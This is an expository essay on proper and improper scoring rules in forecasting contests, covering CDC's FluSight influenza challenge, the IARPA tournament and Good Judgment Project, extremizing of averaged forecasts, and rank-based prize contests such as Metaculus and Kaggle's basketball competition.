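To test whether the incentive mattered in practice, Bracher used the national forecasts submitted in 2016–17 by a Los Alamos National Laboratory team that had done well for several years. Bracher treated each forecast as the team's true belief, calculated the report with the best expected multibin score, and scored both against what happened. The calculation did not use the outcomes, so the team could have done it at the time.

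| Target | Average score as submitted | Average score after optimizing |
|---|---|---|
| Illness 1 week ahead | −0.30 | −0.19 |
| Illness 2 weeks ahead | −0.81 | −0.75 |
| Illness 3 weeks ahead | −0.85 | −0.78 |
| Illness 4 weeks ahead | −0.89 | −0.84 |
| Onset week | −0.39 | −0.33 |
| Peak week | −0.48 | −0.43 |
| Peak intensity | −0.62 | −0.59 |

The altered forecasts scored better on all seven targets. Converted back to probabilities, the one-week-ahead score rises from 0.74 to 0.83, and the other gains are between about 3% and 7%. But the altered forecasts would have been less useful. Those for illness one week ahead were rows of spikes separated by gaps, which Bracher thought unlikely to help public health experts.

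This result comes from one good team in one season, and sharpening a forecast is riskier for a team that is already overconfident. Bracher also didn't rerank the teams, so it's unclear whether gains of this size would have moved a team up the rankings.

Nobody has shown that a team exploited the rule. Bracher strongly doubted that anyone had done so deliberately and worried more that it could happen by accident. Modelers routinely adjust a model until it scores well on past seasons under the contest's own rule, which can sharpen its forecasts without anyone intending it. At least one team was partly protected. Brooks, Farrow and colleagues (2018), in *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions*, used the ordinary logarithmic score to weight the parts of their combined model and for most internal evaluation, partly because it was proper. The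 multibin score had spread well beyond the contest by then, and Bracher lists a dozen research papers that used it.

### The reply and the first change of rule

Reich, Osthus and colleagues (2019) responded in the same journal with *Reply to Bracher*. Eight people signed it, including Matthew Biggerstaff of CDC's Influenza Division and Dave Osthus of Los Alamos, whose team's forecasts Bracher had altered. Its subtitle gives the aim as "to maximize public health interpretability", and Bracher describes the reply as a discussion of how useful different scores are in public health.

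They had a point about interpretability. A multibin score converts into roughly the probability a team gave to being within half a percentage point of the actual value, which a health official can use. The ordinary score converts into the probability of hitting the exact tenth of a point, which few officials need to know. The signatories also didn't dispute the mathematics. All eight had co-written an assessment of the contest, published earlier in 2019, in which they mentioned that the score was improper.

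CDC nevertheless stopped counting neighboring bins starting with the 2019–20 season, a change that *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* attributes to Bracher's work and the reply. According to *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno*, the new rule counted only the probability assigned to the bin containing the outcome. It kept an older floor of −10, which prevents an infinite penalty when a team rules out something that then happens. The floor technically makes the score improper too, because a forecaster can gain by rounding a very unlikely bin down to zero, but the gain is tiny and exists only for bins with a chance below about 1 in 8,000.

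CDC had included neighboring bins to make the scores easier to interpret, and there is no sign that anyone wanted bolder forecasts. But CDC also used the scores to rank teams, so the change affected which forecast a team should submit to rank well. Partial credit on an AI test can likewise change which answer a model should give to score well. Bracher proposed ranking teams with a proper score and publishing the more easily interpreted measures beside it.

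### The weighted interval score

The COVID-19 pandemic prompted the next change. Bins work only if everyone can agree on sensible ones beforehand, which is hard when nobody knows how large an outbreak will get. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from many research groups, instead asked for a median and a set of intervals, such as a range with an 80% chance of containing the outcome. Bracher, the statistician Tilmann Gneiting, and two signatories of the reply, Evan Ray and Nicholas Reich, explained how to score these forecasts in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020).

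FluSight adopted this format in 2021–22, along with a new target, the number of patients admitted to hospital with laboratory-confirmed influenza. The weighted interval score penalizes a team for each interval's width and for the distance by which the outcome misses it. Suppose a team's 80% interval is 100 to 200 admissions. The penalty for width is a tenth of 100, or 10 points. An outcome of 190 adds no further penalty for this interval, but an outcome of 230 adds 30 points because it is 30 admissions above the upper limit.

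If the team raises the upper end by one admission, the extra width adds 0.1 to its penalty, but the penalty for missing falls by 1 if the outcome lies above the interval. The change lowers the expected penalty as long as the chance of such an outcome is more than 10%, so the team should stop where it believes that chance is exactly 10%. An honest 80% interval ends at that point because it leaves 10% on each side. The score is proper because the same argument works for the lower end and for every other interval, since the penalty for width depends on the interval's stated probability.

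For K intervals that leave out a total probability of αₖ each, the whole score is

[½ |y − m| + Σ ((αₖ/2) × widthₖ + missₖ)] / (K + ½),

where y is the outcome, m is the median and missₖ is the distance from the outcome to interval k, or zero if the outcome is inside. Lower is better. Absolute error was improper when the report was a probability, but it works for the first term because the team is reporting a median, and the median is the number that minimizes expected absolute error. If a team shrinks all its intervals to a single number, the entire score reduces to the distance between that number and the outcome.

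The score therefore penalizes near misses only slightly, as CDC had wanted in 2015, and teams still get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Unlike the logarithmic score, it depends only on the median and the ends of the intervals, so how a team spreads probability between those points doesn't affect it.

### What CDC ranks by now

In *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, CDC took logarithms of the admission counts before scoring forecasts, so that errors were measured roughly as a proportion of each state's admissions. With raw counts, California would affect the rankings far more than Alaska. Taking logarithms keeps the score proper, since a 10% chance of more than 200 admissions is also a 10% chance that the logarithm exceeds ln(200). CDC then divided each model's score by that of a baseline that carries the latest weekly figure forward. The result works like a skill score,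 except that 1 means no better than the baseline and lower is better.

That division could reward boldness again, because CDC describes the figure as a ratio of geometric means, which give extra weight to very good (low) scores. Suppose an honest forecaster scores 4 every time, while an overconfident one alternates between 1 and 9. The honest forecaster has the better ordinary average, 4 against 5, but the overconfident one has the better geometric mean, 3 against 4. CDC's summary doesn't make entirely clear at which step it takes the geometric mean. If it does so over individual forecasts, the ranking isn't proper even though each score is. Averaging each model's scores in the ordinary way first would largely avoid the problem.

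CDC also publishes coverage, the share of outcomes that fell inside a model's intervals, which is much easier to understand. Nine models' 95% intervals contained more than 90% of outcomes in 2023–24. Coverage would be a bad way to rank the teams, because anyone could reach 100% with an interval from zero to a million. CDC publishes it next to the ranking, so officials can see how far to trust the intervals and teams have little reason to widen them.

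The contest is still running, and CDC's *Flu forecasting* page carried forecasts as of November 11, 2026. The *FluSight forecast hub* guidelines for 2025–26 kept hospital admissions as the main target, in the same format, and added optional targets such as the share of emergency visits due to influenza. Teams may skip weeks and places. Under the early rules, a forecast that a team didn't submit scored −10, the same as one that gave the actual outcome zero probability. In the 2023–24 evaluation, CDC instead excluded models that had submitted less than 75% of the forecasts.

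Because of these changes, Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026), who review ten seasons in *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, have to use one scale up to 2019–20 and another from 2021–22. They can still say that CDC's combined forecast ranked near the top every year. They also find that statistical models generally beat both machine-learning models and mechanistic models, which simulate how infection spreads, in the earlier seasons but not consistently in the later ones. The target, the format and the score all changed at once, so the scores alone can't show which change, if any, was responsible for this difference.

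Rescoring the old forecasts helps only in part. Bracher, Ray and colleagues did this for 26 models from 2016–17 by treating each bin as a single value at its center and applying the weighted interval score. That puts old and new forecasts on the same kind of scale, but the old ones still predict doctor visits rather than hospital admissions. The teams also made them under the multibin rule, which rewarded sharpened forecasts, so the new score would penalize any model that had learned to sharpen its forecasts for that rule.

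## The US intelligence forecasting tournament and the Good Judgment Project

Intelligence agencies rarely made forecasts that anyone could score, so they mostly avoided the question of how to score them. An analyst might write that a coup "could" happen or is "quite possible". As Tetlock and Mellers (2011) point out in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, a reader can't tell whether "quite possible" means one chance in ten or seven in ten. If the coup happens, the first reading gets a Brier score of 0.81 and the second gets 0.09, so the same forecast can look terrible or very good depending on which number a reviewer guesses.

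Vague wording also causes problems before the outcome is known. President Kennedy's military advisers gave the Bay of Pigs invasion plan a "fair chance" of success, and *Value of precision* recounts that Kennedy resented that they had not expressed their doubts more clearly.

The psychologists Tetlock and Mellers think that analysts are vague partly to avoid blame. Critics accused American agencies of failing to connect the evidence before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and then of drawing too many connections when they concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. An agency can respond to each scandal by changing its threshold for sounding an alarm, but this reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, and doesn't make analysts better at telling real threats from false ones. An agency that expects blame for both kinds of error is safest writing estimates that no outcome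 can contradict.

The agencies gave other reasons for avoiding numbers. They said that numbers would imply too much rigor, that words conveyed uncertainty better, and that unique events don't have probabilities. Tetlock and Mellers dismiss the first two but take the third more seriously, since no single outcome can show that a forecast of 90% was wrong. Over hundreds of forecasts, though, a reviewer can check whether an analyst is calibrated. Tetlock and Mellers base their account of blame on incentives and general psychological research, and they did not measure how often analysts hedged to avoid blame.

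### Underconfidence among Canadian analysts

One intelligence unit did record numerical probabilities for its forecasts. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts included probabilities, on a nine-value scale from 0/10 to 10/10, only in the internal versions of their reports. Outside experts later judged whether each event had happened.

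The forecasts were very good. About 94% were on the right side of 50%, and the average Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for always forecasting the overall frequency of the events. The main fault was underconfidence. On average, the probabilities were about 8 percentage points too close to 50%.

Mandel and Barnes had to leave out about 16% of the eligible forecasts because their wording was too vague to have a number, and about 20% of the rest because the outcome was unclear. Counting the vague forecasts as 50% would have worsened the average score only to 0.097. Their follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, translated words such as "likely" into numbers for 2,013 forecasts and found underconfidence again. So reviewers can score some verbal forecasts if they can give each word a definite value.

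The underconfidence looks like hedging. It was worse on questions that mattered more to policymakers, where a mistake would bring more blame. It was also worse on harder questions, although people usually become more overconfident as questions get harder. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts were cautious because they had to defend their forecasts to managers and skeptical officials. By contrast, the anonymous political experts in an earlier study by Tetlock were overconfident.

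But the analysts rarely gave probabilities between 40% and 60%, the range someone who only wanted to be safe would choose. They may have underestimated their own ability because they weren't scored regularly. Managers and colleagues also commented on the forecasts before they went into a report, and blending several people's opinions can produce underconfidence even when everyone is honest, as explained below.

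### The questions and the daily score

In 2011, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, began a program to find better ways of forecasting world events. *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments* describes it as four tournaments over four years, in which IARPA supported five university teams. Each team recruited its own forecasters and combined their estimates into a daily probability for every open question. IARPA's official measure was the cumulative Brier score, according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014).

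The Good Judgment Project, run by Tetlock and Mellers at the University of Pennsylvania, was one of the five teams. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the project's main experiments from the first two years. Participants answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before January 1, 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and 199 closed during the two years.

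Exact wording lets everyone agree on how a question resolved, but it also means an odd event can decide the result. One question asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of 2011. The project's best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly how often such events had happened before, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On December 11, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death with a piece of broken glass. The trained teams scored 0.72 on the question, worse than the 0.66 of untrained people working alone. (Tournament scores here and below are half the published ones, which count both outcomes, as Brier's did.) One surprise like this is weak evidence about skill, which is why the tournament needed so many questions.

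The project scored each forecaster's current estimate every day and averaged the daily scores. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance for 50 days and 90% for the next 50, and the event then happens. The daily scores are 0.16 for the first 50 days and 0.01 for the rest, which average 0.085. Without the update, the average would have been 0.16. Forecasters therefore had a reason to keep their estimates current.

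Forecasters who answered enough questions received $150 in the first year and $250 in the second, regardless of their accuracy. Leaderboards showed the best 10% in each experimental group, so forecasters competed for status. Competing for rank can encourage forecasters to exaggerate strategically, but no prize money depended on rank in this tournament.

### Training, teams and superforecasters

Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to different kinds of training and ways of working. In the first year, 1,593 people gave probabilities directly, while others traded in a prediction market. Some of the 1,593 had no training, while others spent about 45 minutes learning either to imagine a wider range of scenarios or to reason with probabilities, for example by starting from how often similar events had happened. Some people worked alone, some worked alone but could see the spread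 of others' forecasts, and some discussed the questions in teams of up to 25.

Both kinds of training improved accuracy, and probability training helped more. Teams did better than people who only saw others' forecasts, who in turn did better than those working entirely alone. The second year kept the most effective methods and added five elite teams of 12, made up of the 60 best forecasters from the first year. The project called them superforecasters. These were the average Brier scores in the second year, on questions that stayed open for at least a month:

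| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Team, no training | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Team, probability training | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Someone who always says 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.25, and untrained people working alone did only slightly better in the first week. Forecasters chose which questions to answer, so picking easy ones would improve a person's raw score. For their main tests, Mellers and colleagues therefore compared each score with other people's scores on the same question. Training and teamwork still helped after the researchers adjusted for how early and how often people forecast.

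The superforecasters' lead is harder to explain, because the experiment had no group of equally good forecasters who stayed in ordinary teams. The project chose superforecasters for their past accuracy, put them in teams with other very good forecasters, and gave them a flattering title. They also made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. The experiment can't separate the effects of these differences, but selection clearly mattered. Mellers (2015), in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, reports that the group didn't fall back towards the average in either of two successive years, as it would have if its first-year results had been luck. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), which covers more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants, also finds that skill persisted, and that cognitive ability,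 political knowledge and open-mindedness helped to predict it.

Most forecasters were well calibrated but slightly overconfident, especially when they claimed certainty. When people gave a forecast of 100%, they were right only about 70% of the time early in a question's life and about 90% of the time near the end. Mellers and colleagues blame forecasters' failure to update their predictions.

### How much the scoring helped

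These experiments can't show how much the Brier score contributed, because all the forecasters had the same goal of minimizing it. Mellers and colleagues rescored the forecasts with two other proper rules, including the logarithmic score, and the main results held. But the forecasts were made with the Brier score in mind, so rescoring them doesn't show what the forecasters would have reported under another rule.

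In the tournament's fourth year, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, randomly assigned forecasters to three kinds of evaluation. One group received Brier scores and a ranking. Another received a monthly score for how well they worked, based half on activity, such as updating forecasts and following news links, and half on other forecasters' ratings of their written reasoning. The third group received both. The comparison matters to intelligence agencies because, as the National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) notes, their analysts are often held accountable more for following procedures than for being accurate.

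Everyone in the three groups had the same training. When Chang and colleagues averaged the forecasts within each group, the Brier-scored group did best, with a Brier score of 0.139. The group with both kinds of evaluation scored 0.149, and the group judged on its methods scored 0.165. The gap widened during the season, which suggests that people learned from their scores. For individual forecasters, the difference was only about 0.01. People judged on their methods wrote more persuasive explanations. Readers changed their own forecasts 10.6% of the time after seeing one, compared with 8.2% for explanations from the Brier-scored group. But when readers changed their forecasts, they gained no more accuracy from these explanations than from the Brier-scored group's.

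Chang and colleagues also had a group that received no scores or feedback. This group did much worse than a Brier-scored group (0.21 against 0.14), though the researchers caution that the two groups were not well matched.

Rewarding accuracy may help mostly by making people try harder. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, ran a separate online experiment in which 1,284 people forecast things like oil prices and COVID-19 cases a few weeks ahead. Some could win $100 for scoring best against the actual outcomes. Others could win it for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A third group knew that the prizes would be awarded at random. The first two groups were about equally accurate on the main measure, and both beat the third and spent a few more minutes on the survey. The similar accuracy of the first two groups suggests that the benefit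 probably doesn't depend much on the exact scoring rule.

The project also randomly assigned people to prediction markets that ranked them by earnings or surveys that ranked them by Brier score. According to *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the survey forecasts. The difference can't be attributed to the reward alone, because traders also saw prices and reacted to one another. None of these experiments compared a proper scoring rule with an improper one for the same kind of probability forecast. They support giving forecasters scores and feedback on accuracy, but don't measure how much a proper rule adds to honesty.

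### Why the average is too cautious

IARPA originally judged the teams by whether they could beat the unweighted average of a crowd's forecasts, as Tetlock (2015) recalls in *Edge Master Class 2015*. The Good Judgment Project's best method gave more weight to some forecasters and to recent forecasts, then extremized the result by moving it closer to 0 or 1. Extremizing can help even though the individual forecasters were already slightly overconfident, because an average can be too cautious even when the forecasts in it are not.

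Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening before anyone looks at the evidence. Three forecasters each find a different, independent piece of evidence, and each piece alone would raise the chance to 70%. All three honestly report 70%, so the average is 70%. But someone who had all three pieces should be much more confident. Each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3, so together they raise the odds from even to 343 to 27, or about 93%. The average can't reach 93% because it can't be higher than the highest forecast in it.

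In 2014, Jonathan Baron and colleagues on the project gave this lack of shared information as one of two reasons for extremizing. The other is random error near the ends of the scale. A forecaster who ought to say 95% can err upwards by only 5 points but downwards by up to 95, so errors tend to pull the average towards the middle.

The usual adjustment turns an average of p into

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ),

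where a is a number chosen by whoever combines the forecasts. If a is 1, nothing changes, and larger values push the result further from 50%. With p = 0.7 and a = 2, the result is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or 0.84. The formula raises the odds to the power a, so a = 3 gives the correct 93% in the example above. If all three forecasters had read the same article instead, they would have had one piece of evidence between them, and the correct value would be a = 1. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) develops this idea into a general model in which the right adjustment depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps.

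Extremizing helped in several tests. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) presents a method that averages the log odds of the forecasts and then extremizes the result. On forecasts from more than 1,300 experts, this method did better than several common ways of combining forecasts. Satopää (2014) also cites the Good Judgment Project's finding that extremizing improved averaged forecasts of international events.

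Mandel and Barnes applied the same formula to the Canadian analysts' individual forecasts. The best value was a = 2.2, which turns 75% into 92%. It reduced the typical gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. Because they chose 2.2 to fit those same forecasts, the gain on new ones would probably be smaller.

Extremizing the combined forecast does not game the score, because the organizer has evidence that the forecast is too close to 50%. A single forecaster who believes 70% and reports 93% has no such evidence, and worsens their expected Brier score by about 0.05.

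### When extremizing fails

The organizer can lose just as much by extremizing when the forecasters share the same information. If 70% was already right, publishing 93% gives an expected Brier score of 0.26, which is worse than the 0.25 from publishing 50%. A group of AI forecasters trained on much the same text could easily have this problem.

The formula also assumes that 50% is the natural starting point. Suppose a type of event happens 10% of the time, and three forecasters with independent evidence each raise their estimate to 20%. Their combined evidence should raise the estimate to about 56%. With a = 3, the formula lowers the 20% average to 1.5%, because it pushes anything under 50% towards zero. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* argues that extremizing should mean moving the average away from the base rate, and that sometimes the average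 needs to move towards it.

*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* also warns that *a* gives the organizer an extra number to tune. Unless past forecasts were perfectly calibrated, some value of *a* will almost always make them look better afterwards, but the next set may need a different value. Mandel and Barnes advise other agencies to study their own forecasts before copying the adjustment. They add that officials who know an agency is cautious may already correct its forecasts mentally, so adjusting the forecasts as well would correct them twice.

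An organizer can make these adjustments only if the relation between people's forecasts and what they know stays roughly the same. Honest reports help because their errors come from limited information and judgment, which past results can reveal. Deliberate distortion can also be correctable if everyone distorts in the same way. If every analyst moved halfway towards 50% to avoid blame, a belief of 80% would become a report of 65%, and the organizer could recover the belief by doubling the report's distance from 50%. But if only some analysts did this, a report of 65% might reflect a belief of either 65% or 80%, and the organizer couldn't tell which from the number alone.

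Looking at each analyst's record would help if analysts' motives stayed the same, but Tetlock and Mellers give a reason to expect them to change. Analysts have an incentive to overstate threats after a missed attack and to understate them after a false alarm. An adjustment based on forecasts made before such a failure could then push the new forecasts in the wrong direction.

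## Prize contests in which only rank counts

The Good Judgment Project's payments to forecasters did not depend on accuracy, but it gave the top 2% the title of superforecaster. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) reports that it also paid for their travel to a conference. Many contests go further and give money only to the top few. One large prize, like the $1 million Netflix offered for the best predictions of how its users would rate films, attracts more attention than many small payments, and organizers find it easier to pay one winner than to pay everyone. But a forecaster who wants the prize cares about finishing first rather than her expected score, so a proper scoring rule no longer makes honesty her best strategy.

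Suppose two rivals both believe that every event on a list has a probability of 0.7, and both report 0.7 throughout. Their Brier scores are equal, so a coin toss decides the prize and each has a 50% chance. Now one of them changes a single report to 0.71. She wins if that event happens and loses if it doesn't, so her chance of winning rises to 70%, while her expected score on that question worsens by only 0.01², or 0.0001. Her rival would then do better by reporting 0.72 on that event, and so on up to 1.

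A forecaster can also improve her chance of winning by misreporting when she and her opponent disagree. If she believes an event has a probability of 0.8 and expects her opponent to report 0.9, an honest report wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. Any report above 0.9 wins if the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modeled two forecasters who care partly about their own score under a proper scoring rule and partly about beating each other. They found that such forecasters should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1, and they showed how someone using the forecasts could correct for this. Witkowski and colleagues cite a later model in which the plain average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than that of honest ones. But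 an organizer can collect honest forecasts and, if their average is overcautious, correct it by moving it closer to 0 or 1.

### Luck in a large field

A contest with many entrants can reward inaccurate forecasts even if nobody exaggerates on purpose. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated a contest with 300 entrants and 100 yes-or-no questions, whose true probabilities ranged from 5% to 95%. Each entrant's forecasts missed the true probabilities by a fixed amount, up or down at random. These amounts were evenly spread from zero for the best entrant to 30 percentage points for the worst.

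In a match between two entrants, the one whose typical error was 0.05 smaller got the better score about three times in four. But in the full contest of 300 entrants, the winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the most accurate entrants never won.

If every event has a true probability of 50%, a perfect forecaster reports 0.5 each time and scores exactly 25 points in total, where lower is better. An entrant who reports 0.4 or 0.6 at random has an expected score of 26 with a standard deviation of about 1, which gives him around a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. An entrant who reports 0.3 or 0.7 has an expected score of 29 with a standard deviation of 1.8. Among hundreds of such entrants, a few will score about 23 by luck. The most accurate entrants have almost no chance of matching that, because they all submit nearly the same forecasts.

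Adding questions makes it less likely that a worse forecaster will beat a better one. MacKay finds that a forecaster who is off by 0.1 has a 16% chance of beating a perfect one over 100 questions, but only a 2% chance over 400.

Aldous's simulation probably overstates the problem for real contests. Its most accurate entrants lost because they were almost perfect. When Aldous raised everyone's errors, the best entrants soon became the most likely to win, though less clearly than one might expect. The simulated errors were also independent, whereas real forecasters read much the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction. The Good Judgment Project's superforecasters stayed accurate in later years, so its rankings reflected more than luck.

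An accurate forecaster who expects a large field can see that an honest entry is unlikely to finish first. She can improve her chances by deliberately adding errors to her forecasts.

### When the leader should hedge

MacKay hedged late in the York World Cup contest to protect a lead. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) show in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that a much better forecaster can, from the start, have the same incentive to hedge. This challenges a common belief among organizers that contestants will be roughly honest if a contest has enough questions.

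In their main example, one contestant knows the true probability of every event, and the others know nothing and report 50% each time. Suppose the outcome she favors always has a 60% probability. If she reports 60%, she beats the others when that outcome happens on more than 55% of the questions. If she reports 55%, it only has to happen on more than 52.5%. In general, the share she must exceed is halfway between her report and 50%.

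| Number of questions | Chance of winning if she reports 60% | Chance of winning if she reports 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84% | 94% |
| 400 | 98% | 99.9% |

By hedging, she accepts a worse expected score in exchange for a safer lead. The required shares don't depend on the number of questions, so hedging remains the better strategy in a longer contest. Monroe and colleagues prove a more general version of this. For example, if the true probabilities are 90% and there are at least 32 questions, a report of 70% does better than any report close to 90%, as long as the others report roughly what they believe. It follows that the contest has no equilibrium in which everyone is nearly honest. (In an equilibrium, no contestant can gain by changing strategy alone.)

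The gain can be tiny, though. With 32 questions and true probabilities of 90%, an honest expert already beats the others more than 99.9% of the time. A forecaster that far ahead has little practical reason to calculate how much to hedge. The incentive matters more to someone with a modest lead, like the contestant with 100 questions in the table.

With only one question, both contestants exaggerate. The informed contestant claims certainty, and the uninformed one forecasts 0 or 1 at random. Nobody has worked out the full equilibrium for more than two questions.

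Monroe and colleagues also prove that two contestants will be approximately honest under three conditions. Each must be unsure enough about the other's reports and the outcomes that the difference between their final scores could vary widely. The possible differences must be spread smoothly, without a large chance of an exact tie. Finally, each must think their own chance of winning is between about 20% and 80%. A slightly better score then raises the chance of winning by a nearly constant amount, so contestants do best by maximizing their expected score, and under a proper rule they do that by reporting honestly.

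The two rivals who both believe the probability is 0.7 don't meet these conditions, because each knows exactly what the other will report. If they were uncertain about each other's forecasts, neither would gain a meaningful advantage by reporting 0.71 instead.

When the conditions hold, the largest departure from honesty shrinks roughly with the fourth root of the number of questions, so 16 times as many questions would halve it. But extra questions make it clearer who is better, and eventually the weaker contestant has no real chance of winning. With more than two contestants, each has to beat the best score among the others, which brings back the incentive to exaggerate. Monroe and colleagues therefore expect even good forecasters to exaggerate in a typical contest, though they haven't proved it.

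### Good Judgment Open and Metaculus

Good Judgment Open is a public forecasting site that grew out of the Good Judgment Project. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found that its scoring rule was improper even for a forecaster who didn't care about rank. The site averaged a forecaster's daily Brier scores over the time a question stayed open. Some questions close early if the event happens, and forecasts made before then count much more than if the question had run to its deadline.

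Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening at the end of the second week. If it doesn't happen then, it never will, and the question stays open for the rest of the year. A forecaster reports p for the first two weeks and 0 after that. If the event happens, those two weeks are the whole question, and her score is (1 − p)². If it doesn't, they are only 2 weeks out of 52, and her score is (2/52) × p². Her expected score is therefore

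0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²,

which is lowest when p is about 74%. That report has an expected score of 0.026, compared with 0.081 for the honest 10%. Dividing by the planned 52 weeks in both cases would make the rule proper again, because a day's forecast would then count equally whether or not the event happened.

Sempere and Lawsen cite a question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office. The site's early forecasts were too high, as the rule would encourage. They doubt that forecasters did this deliberately, and one example isn't enough to distinguish the rule's effect from ordinary overestimation. The intelligence tournament also averaged daily scores, so its winning methods may have benefited from the same flaw. Sempere and Lawsen think the benefit might have been 10% to 20% of the score in some cases. But they note that the Good Judgment Project reported a lead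 of at least 35% over the other teams, so it would probably have won anyway.

The site let people choose their questions, which created another problem. A forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.09 could expect to worsen it by answering any question with a true probability between 10% and 90%, even if she knew that probability exactly. The company recruited its professional forecasters from the top 2%, so anyone trying to reach that group had a reason to skip the uncertain questions.

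Metaculus gave cash prizes to the top finishers in some tournaments. Sempere and Lawsen simulated one with five questions, in which a perfect forecaster competed against 30 others. When she reported honestly, she finished in the top three 13.5% of the time, not much better than the 10% or so she would get by luck. Distorting her forecast on one question raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. Once a tournament had more than about ten questions, she gained much less from distorting a single forecast.

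Competing for rank also discourages forecasters from sharing what they know. One top-ten Metaculus forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen that he or she had begun to comment less, especially in tournaments with prizes. The organizers of a $50,000 tournament on AI progress eventually required at least three comments from each participant.

Metaculus replaced its points system in late 2023. Its new peer score is the difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and the average of everyone else's. Tournaments now divide the prize money among forecasters with positive totals, in proportion to the square of each total. Forecasters can now win money without finishing in the top few, but squaring still rewards some risk-taking, since doubling a total roughly quadruples the payment.

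### Gambling in Kaggle's basketball contests

The weather and influenza cases offered little or no evidence of deliberate misreporting. Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests, provides some. It has run a contest on the US college basketball tournament since 2014. *Building an NCAA men's basketball predictive model and quantifying its success* (2014) reports that the first contest had more than 400 submissions and a grand prize of $15,000. Google's *One Shining AI Moment* announced a later contest with $100,000 in prizes. The 2026 contest had 3,485 entries, according to LaRock's *Fail Better, Then Finish 21st* (2026).

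Entrants in the men's contest submitted a probability for each of the 2,278 possible pairings of the 68 teams. *To Gamble or Not to Gamble in Kaggle's March Madness Competition*, written by a contestant, explains that only 63 games counted towards the score. For years Kaggle scored entries by their average logarithmic loss. An honest forecast of 50% on an even game has a loss of 0.69. An entrant who instead forecasts a near-certain win for one team, and is right, lowers their average loss over the 63 games by 0.011.

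Arfa (2015) finished 79th of 341 teams with a score of 0.480, and the median team scored 0.489. One lucky guess on an even game would have moved the median team past Arfa. In a presentation about the contest, Arfa lists "Gamble more" among the lessons and recommends changing a few predictions by hand. Arfa adds that most of the top teams did this, and so did most of the bottom teams. This is what one would expect if gambling spreads out the scores without improving them on average.

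Andrew Landgraf, a statistician at the research organization Battelle, gave a more detailed account after beating over 440 competitors in 2017. Battelle's *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket* explains that he used one model to estimate the probability that each team would win and another to predict what the other entrants would submit. He then simulated the tournament and the rival entries 10,000 times and searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five, the places that won prizes.

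In an interview reproduced in the blog post *wisdom of week 20* (2017), Landgraf estimated that honest probabilities would have had a 15% chance of reaching the top five, compared with 25% for the optimized submission. The 25% was for two entries, so misreporting did not account for all of the gain. Kaggle allowed each contestant two entries, so anyone could back one team in the first and its opponent in the second, and be sure that one of them was right.

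Kaggle later switched from the logarithmic score to the Brier score. *NCAA Basketball March Mania 2023*, an entrant's account, reports a Brier score of 0.188, and *Kaggle Competition*, a guide to the 2026 contest, also describes Brier scoring. Entrants still have an incentive to gamble under the Brier score, and some gambles are safer. One wrong forecast made with complete certainty would ruin an entry under the logarithmic score, but it worsens the average Brier score over 63 games by at most 0.016. The 2023 entrant still adjusted some forecasts by hand to make them more extreme.

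These accounts show that some capable forecasters, including a winner, submitted probabilities they didn't believe. The accounts come from a few people who chose to describe their methods, so they don't establish how common gambling was.

### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic contest, one in which the same reports and outcomes always produce the same winner, can make honesty strictly better than every other report. A contestant can choose from infinitely many reports, but the prize can depend on the outcomes in only finitely many ways, so many different reports must give exactly the same chance of winning. In the example with two rivals, reports of 0.71 and 0.72 are equally good against a report of 0.70.

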